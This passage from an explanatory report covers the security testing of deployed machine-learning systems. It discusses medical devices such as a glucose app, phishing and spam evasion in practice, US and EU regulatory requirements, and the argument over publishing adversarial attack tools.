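Testing a model only on input files, without its sensors, can miss security flaws in the equipment that produces those files. The researchers found known security flaws in equipment compatible with nine of the 20 devices. One of the nine, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its developers had assessed the security of the software but not of the camera, which came with a computer running Windows 7. An intruder could exploit a known flaw in Windows 7 to alter the photographs before IDx-DR received them.

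Separate tests can also miss flaws that are more dangerous together, such as one that exposes a patient's insulin doses and another that lets an attacker change the glucose readings.

For 11 of the 20 devices, the researchers list no security guideline that the manufacturer followed. This may reflect brief public summaries as much as poor security. They also knew of no real attack on a blood glucose management system.

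### How attackers evade models in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no case that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

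This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page an attacker had optimised until the detector was confident it was harmless. Successful attacks may also go unreported. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

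Simple methods can be faster even when they need more queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. A real attacker might well prefer the faster method, although researchers would usually rate it as less effective.

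Deployed systems can also give attackers too little feedback to guide a search. Facebook's spam defences have several layers, the first of which are designed to block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. URET's search would be difficult to run here because it requires a score for every candidate.

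*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders can't get the gradients or query the model. The argument is reasonable for a private model on a company's own network, but the Gmail attackers had exact gradients because the model was public. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a review of supposedly real-world attacks, concludes that robust models are most useful when data theft has exposed the model or users receive a copy they can take apart. Publishing the model creates the same risk.

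### What a deployment test should specify

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend defining the attacker's goals and abilities in relation to the whole system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise point out that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice they are parts of larger systems. For a glucose app, a tester would need to specify at least the following:

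| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | The attacker can alter readings in transit and see the suggested dose, but not the model |
| Query limit | One reading every five minutes |
| Editable features | Current and future monitor readings, but not past readings, meals or finger-prick results |
| Input checks | The app rejects readings outside the monitor's range and changes faster than 4 mg/dL per minute |
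| Human review | The patient approves each dose, or the pump delivers it automatically |
| Consequences | The extra insulin delivered and the patient's lowest glucose level afterwards |

The query limit alone can rule out an attack. With one reading every five minutes, an attacker can try only 288 inputs a day on the live app. URET's brute-force search can need 324 model calls for its first round on a four-character domain label. An attacker who has a copy of the model has no such limit, so testers have to state whether they assume the attacker has one.

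Input checks and human review affect how often an attack does harm:

P(harm) = P(passes checks) × P(fools model, if it passes) × P(someone acts on the error)

If 30% of an attack's inputs pass the app's checks, 80% of those fool the model, and patients accept half of the resulting doses, the attack causes a wrong dose 12% of the time. A more cautious attack might pass the checks 90% of the time but then fool the model only 40% of the time. With the same patient acceptance rate, it would cause a wrong dose 18% of the time. In a test of the model alone, the first attack would appear twice as dangerous, although the second would cause more wrong doses.

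These probabilities also depend on one another. A patient who has just eaten may accept a high reading that would seem implausible before breakfast, so multiplying the average rates from separate tests can give the wrong answer. Testing the complete system avoids this problem. If that could endanger patients, simulated patients and a real monitor, like those in Bird and colleagues' experiment, are a reasonable substitute.

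### Official requirements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its adversarial machine learning taxonomy in March 2025. The taxonomy defines evasion and other attacks and classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It gives testers a shared vocabulary, but its use is voluntary and it doesn't specify a test or a passing score.

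The FDA is more specific about connected equipment. Elnawawy and colleagues criticised older FDA guidance for focusing on communication between medical devices and IT networks. The agency's June 2025 cybersecurity guidance asks manufacturers to consider threats to the whole device system and to submit security test results. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists evasion among the threats. Such guidance is not legally binding, but US law requires manufacturers of connected devices to submit cybersecurity plans.

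Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, this includes measures against adversarial examples, and the solutions should suit the system's risks and context. The article doesn't set an acceptable attack success rate.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a political agreement in May 2026 settled that the high-risk rules do cover AI medical devices,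 which had been a recurring question.

A system sold before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A glucose app that goes on sale in 2027 and keeps the same basic design might therefore never have to meet Article 15, though medical device laws would still apply.

### The argument over publishing attack tools

Eykholt and colleagues considered keeping URET private because criminals could misuse it. They published it, arguing that malicious actors can build such tools anyway and that researchers need them to study attacks and develop defences.

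Pierazzi and colleagues, by contrast, shared the code for their Android attack only with researchers who request access. The attack produced an evasive version of every detected malicious app that the software could process without an error, usually in under two minutes. They describe the threat as "adversarial-malware as a service".

Restricting code also makes attacks harder to compare and check. Eykholt and colleagues say they couldn't compare URET with Pierazzi and colleagues' software because it was private. Public code lets other people find mistakes. Cinà and colleagues, for example, found that one of Foolbox's attacks failed on most images even with no limit on how much it could change them. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include Pierazzi, favour releasing source code for this reason, but found that only half of the papers they reviewed had released theirs.

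The two positions are closer than they look, because some tools are more dangerous than others. Pierazzi and colleagues' software can already disguise a particular type of malware, while a general search method needs much more work to do so.

Nasr and colleagues reported their Gmail attack to Google, helped deploy a defence, and published the results and the defence code. They withheld the attack code, but universities can request it. This approach seems sensible for attacks on a specific product, since the company can fix the problem before anyone else can exploit it. It would work less well for a general toolkit such as URET, which has no single vendor to warn and is useful mainly because developers can run it on their own models.
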